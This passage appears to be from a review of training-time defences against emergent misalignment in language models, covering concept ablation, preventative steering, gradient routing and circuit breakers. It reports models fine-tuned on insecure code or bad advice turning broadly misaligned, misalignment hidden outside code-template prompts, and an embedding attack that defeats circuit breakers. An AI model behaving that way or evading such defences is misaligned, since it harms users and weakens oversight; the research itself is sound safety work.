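2. Break them into directions with a sparse autoencoder or with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.
3. Have a researcher interpret the directions and pick out the unwanted ones.
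4. Fine-tune the original model with those directions removed from its activations.

If v is an unwanted direction with length 1, the model replaces each activation h with its projection

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. An activation further along v, such as (2.6, 1.8), gives the same h′. Later layers therefore receive the same input in both cases, so moving h along v during training has no benefit.

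If a concept's direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can rebuild the concept from the rest of their input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which applies the same formula to a finished model, therefore removes the direction at all 80 layers. This reduced derailed responses from 44 in 100 to 14, while removing a random direction left 42.

### Less misalignment from insecure code

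Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. They treated writing insecure code as the task a developer wants the model to learn. Some of the unwanted directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. Removing directions found by principal component analysis made Qwen 18 times less misaligned on general questions than ordinary fine-tuning did, and Mistral 6 times less. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Removing directions found with sparse autoencoders worked less well.

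Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list the Qwen results as 0.5% misaligned answers and 84.8% vulnerable code. In their own experiments, the coding model produced vulnerable code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model therefore still learned most of the task despite the block, though these figures probably come from separate experiments. An 18-fold reduction to 0.5% implies that about 9% of answers were misaligned without the block, but the rate for their ordinarily fine-tuned model was only 4.0%.

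Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether removing the directions reduced misalignment only because the models learned less. They trained other models on fewer insecure examples. When both groups wrote equally vulnerable code, these models were much more misaligned than those trained with the directions removed. Directions chosen by researchers also worked better than random or top-ranked ones, so interpreting the directions helped.

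Stopping fine-tuning early may be a stronger alternative to concept ablation than training on less data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved models throughout fine-tuning and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But choosing when to stop requires a test that detects the misalignment. Concept ablation needs no examples of the bad behaviour, so it could in principle help with bad behaviour that appears only after deployment.

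General questions can miss misalignment too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. They did not test concept ablation, but its 18-fold and 6-fold reductions would be more convincing if they also held on prompts that resemble the training data.

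### Cues that hold in every training example

Casademunt and colleagues also built multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious cue always agreed with the right answer during training. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which also matched the gender associated with a profession. In another, the model saw two questions at once, on subjects such as sports and sentiment, and had to learn to ignore one of them.

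The test data reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it completely would get every answer wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was near 0% in some cases, and removing the cue's directions raised it to near 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal component analysis here but worse on insecure code, so a developer cannot settle on one tool in advance.

The method failed on one pair of grammatical questions, where the model had to separate subject–verb agreement from pronoun choice. The researchers had trouble isolating directions for such closely related concepts. Even with the right directions, removing an unwanted concept would also remove part of a wanted concept that overlaps with it. If the two directions have a cosine of c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length, which is 80% when c is 0.6 but only 31% when c is 0.95.

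### Why a leaky block can be enough

Neel Nanda, who helped develop the method, argued in February 2026 that gradient descent usually finds the easiest way to do well in training. A block has to be very robust if getting round it is the only way for the model to do well. If the model can also do well by learning the intended solution, the block only has to be harder to get round than that solution is to learn. A penalty on a probe's score doesn't meet this condition when hiding the property from the probe is easier than changing the behaviour.

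A linear model shows how much of an unwanted cue a block can let through and still work. Suppose the answer y is 1 or −1, the intended feature equals y, and the unwanted cue equals 3y in training. The model predicts w₁ · y + w₂ · 3y, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes w₂ three times as fast as w₁ and ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The cue then supplies 90% of the prediction. If the cue reverses to −3y, the prediction becomes −0.8y, which always has the wrong sign.

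If we now block 95% of the cue during training, 0.15y remains, and gradient descent ends at w₁ = 0.98 and w₂ = 0.15. When the cue is reversed, the model predicts 0.96y. Even if the reversed cue returns at full strength, the model predicts 0.54y, which is still always right. But if there were no intended feature, training would set w₂ to 6.7 and fit the data perfectly using the remaining 5% of the cue, so the block would achieve nothing.

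With longer training, a real network can still learn an unwanted trait in other ways. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked weight updates along a direction they had found by comparing labelled good and bad answers. After one pass through the insecure code used for training, 0.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. After two passes, 3.3% were, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning, while the share of vulnerable code rose from 78.8% to 93.6%. These later gains on the coding task may have been easier to learn with the unwanted trait than without it.

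Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that their method rules out certain concepts but doesn't force any particular solution, so a model could still learn a different bad generalization that nobody anticipated.

### A few judgements in place of many labels

A person has to decide which directions the task should not need. This requires far fewer judgements than labelling every example, but each one matters more because a mistake affects the whole dataset. The judgements also take considerable manual work, and Casademunt and colleagues found that automated interpretation was not yet as good as a researcher's.

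Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used a language model to decide which concepts to suppress. They fine-tuned networks to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite examined the units of a sparse autoencoder, and during training they suppressed the units that it had classified in three separate runs as artefacts, such as formatting. In one network, this raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. Suppressing the same number of medically relevant units instead made predictions worse, which is good evidence that the choice of concepts mattered.

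But deleting the artefacts from the notes before training gave 0.855, almost the same improvement. With another network and layer, suppression slightly lowered the AUC. All the notes came from one institution, so the experiment does not show whether the method helps at another hospital.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to avoid relying on a person's judgement. They fine-tune a model normally, find the strongest direction in each weight update, then start again and remove that direction from every gradient. They expect the strongest direction to represent the unwanted trait because all the examples share the trait, while a varied task spreads over many directions. If the task is narrow, the strongest direction could represent the task instead. They suggest that developers inspect the directions before removing them, which again requires human judgement.

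Unlike activation projection, this method leaves the original model's use of a concept intact and only limits new reliance on it. On a model trained to give bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned general answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Activation projection, which removed the same automatically chosen directions from activations, reduced them to 1.3%. With about 800 answers per model, those reduced rates amount to roughly 4 and 10 misaligned answers. Activation projection preserved the medical task better, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against 2.28, so the comparison does not clearly favour either method.

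### Adding the trait during training

*Preventative steering* does the opposite, adding the unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 along with *persona vectors*, the directions it uses. To find the vector for a trait such as malice, developers subtract the model's average activations when it behaves well from those when it shows the trait. They then add a multiple of this vector during fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, this means the model doesn't need to move in that direction itself to fit the data. Here too, a person names a trait instead of labelling the fine-tuning examples.

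*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions like those in the training data. A high share on the second kind means that the model learned its task.

| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steered | Task, ordinary | Task, steered |
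|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated general misalignment but often stopped the model from learning the task, probably because giving bad advice is close to the trait being steered. It also failed in reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with steering, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the steering strength. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected ordinary conversations reduced general misalignment almost as much and still let the model learn the tasks, though Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that mixing can hide misalignment.

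Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that the added vector reverses the gradient, so training pushes activations away from the trait, in addition to removing the need to learn it. Random vectors of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. When the researchers removed the reversed part of the gradient, the defence weakened but did not disappear, so the reversal is only part of the explanation. Strong settings also prevented the model from learning to write in capital letters, a harmless habit in the same data.

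Steering with a vector for one trait can also affect another. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model towards hallucination during training. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated heavily. In a larger Qwen model, steering towards sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one test but lowered harmfulness on another. General knowledge hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single run.

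### Confining a capability to chosen weights

*Gradient routing* lets a model learn the unwanted concept, but only in a part of the network that developers can later delete. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training example, so that, for example, text about viruses updates only certain neurons. The method needs labels on examples or words, but the labels can be incomplete. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one dimension of a model, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too, an effect they call *absorption*. With incomplete labels, routing removed unwanted knowledge better than leaving the labelled text out of training, but it somewhat reduced general performance.

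Later evaluations disagree about how much this approach harms a model's general performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to isolate memorized text and found that it made models worse even before anything was deleted. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed which gradients the mask blocks and trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. General learning slowed by only 6%. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to recover its biology, compared with 13 million after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Strictly filtering the data was just as durable, but it lost more general knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea to models made of many smaller expert networks, where developers could remove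 the experts that hold hazardous knowledge.

### Rerouting harmful representations

*Circuit breakers* change a model's activations on harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compare each activation h with the original model's activation h₀ and minimize

max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text, and ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text.

If h₀ is (1, 0), an activation of (0.6, 0.8) on harmful text has a loss of 0.6, and an activation of (0, 1) has a loss of 0. A second loss term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. People have to supply examples of both harmful and ordinary text, and the model was most robust to harms similar to those in the examples.

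Circuit breakers, which change a model's internal representations, reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8% across direct requests and nine kinds of attack, with less than a 1% loss of general ability. Much of this benefit may be available without changing the representations. On a smaller set of attacks, using a probe to stop harmful responses reduced the rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, although the attackers did not try to fool the probe.

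*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to one of the attacks, which alters the numbers that represent the input words, and the attack then succeeded every time. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals. The argument from least resistance is weak here because an attacker wants harmful output and has no use for an easier, harmless solution. Circuit breakers can still be better than the alternatives. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites earlier benchmarking that ranked them best at resisting attempts to undo a model's safeguards.
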